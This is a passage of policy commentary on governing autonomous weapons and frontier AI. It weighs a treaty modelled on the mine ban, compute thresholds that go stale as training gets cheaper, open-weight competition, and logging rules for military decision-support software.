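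The most practical objection to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons is that the leading military powers won't join. According to CIGI, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, warned in February that negotiations could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". Treaty supporters can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which governments negotiated outside the CCW and which most countries joined without the United States, Russia or China. Løvold thinks supporters of rules on autonomous weapons will now have to take a similar route. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban because they feared Russia, so a treaty like it may lose members when they most want the weapon. Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the dispute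 over whether to have a binding treaty has itself halted progress.

A common objection to technical rules for AI developers is that they go out of date. Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in 2028, which is still above the EU's threshold but far below California's. A regulator can adjust a threshold or judge models by what they can do, and the EU's law allows both. That requires officials who can test a frontier model themselves, and the companies are competing to hire the same people.

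Opponents also say that strict rules hold back careful companies while open-weight models from elsewhere stay available. This is a good reason not to rely on one country's law, but a weaker reason to have no law at all. Most people use the models that are easiest to get, and delaying access by several months gives governments time to improve the screening of materials.

Procedural rules could cover the decision-support systems that weapons rules miss. A law could require armed forces to log what the software recommended, test whether reviewers catch deliberate errors, and report how often reviewers reject a recommended target. Such a law would not need to define an autonomous weapon. Armed forces would object that these records reveal their methods, which is a reason to show the records to a legislature's intelligence committee or an inspector general before publishing anything.
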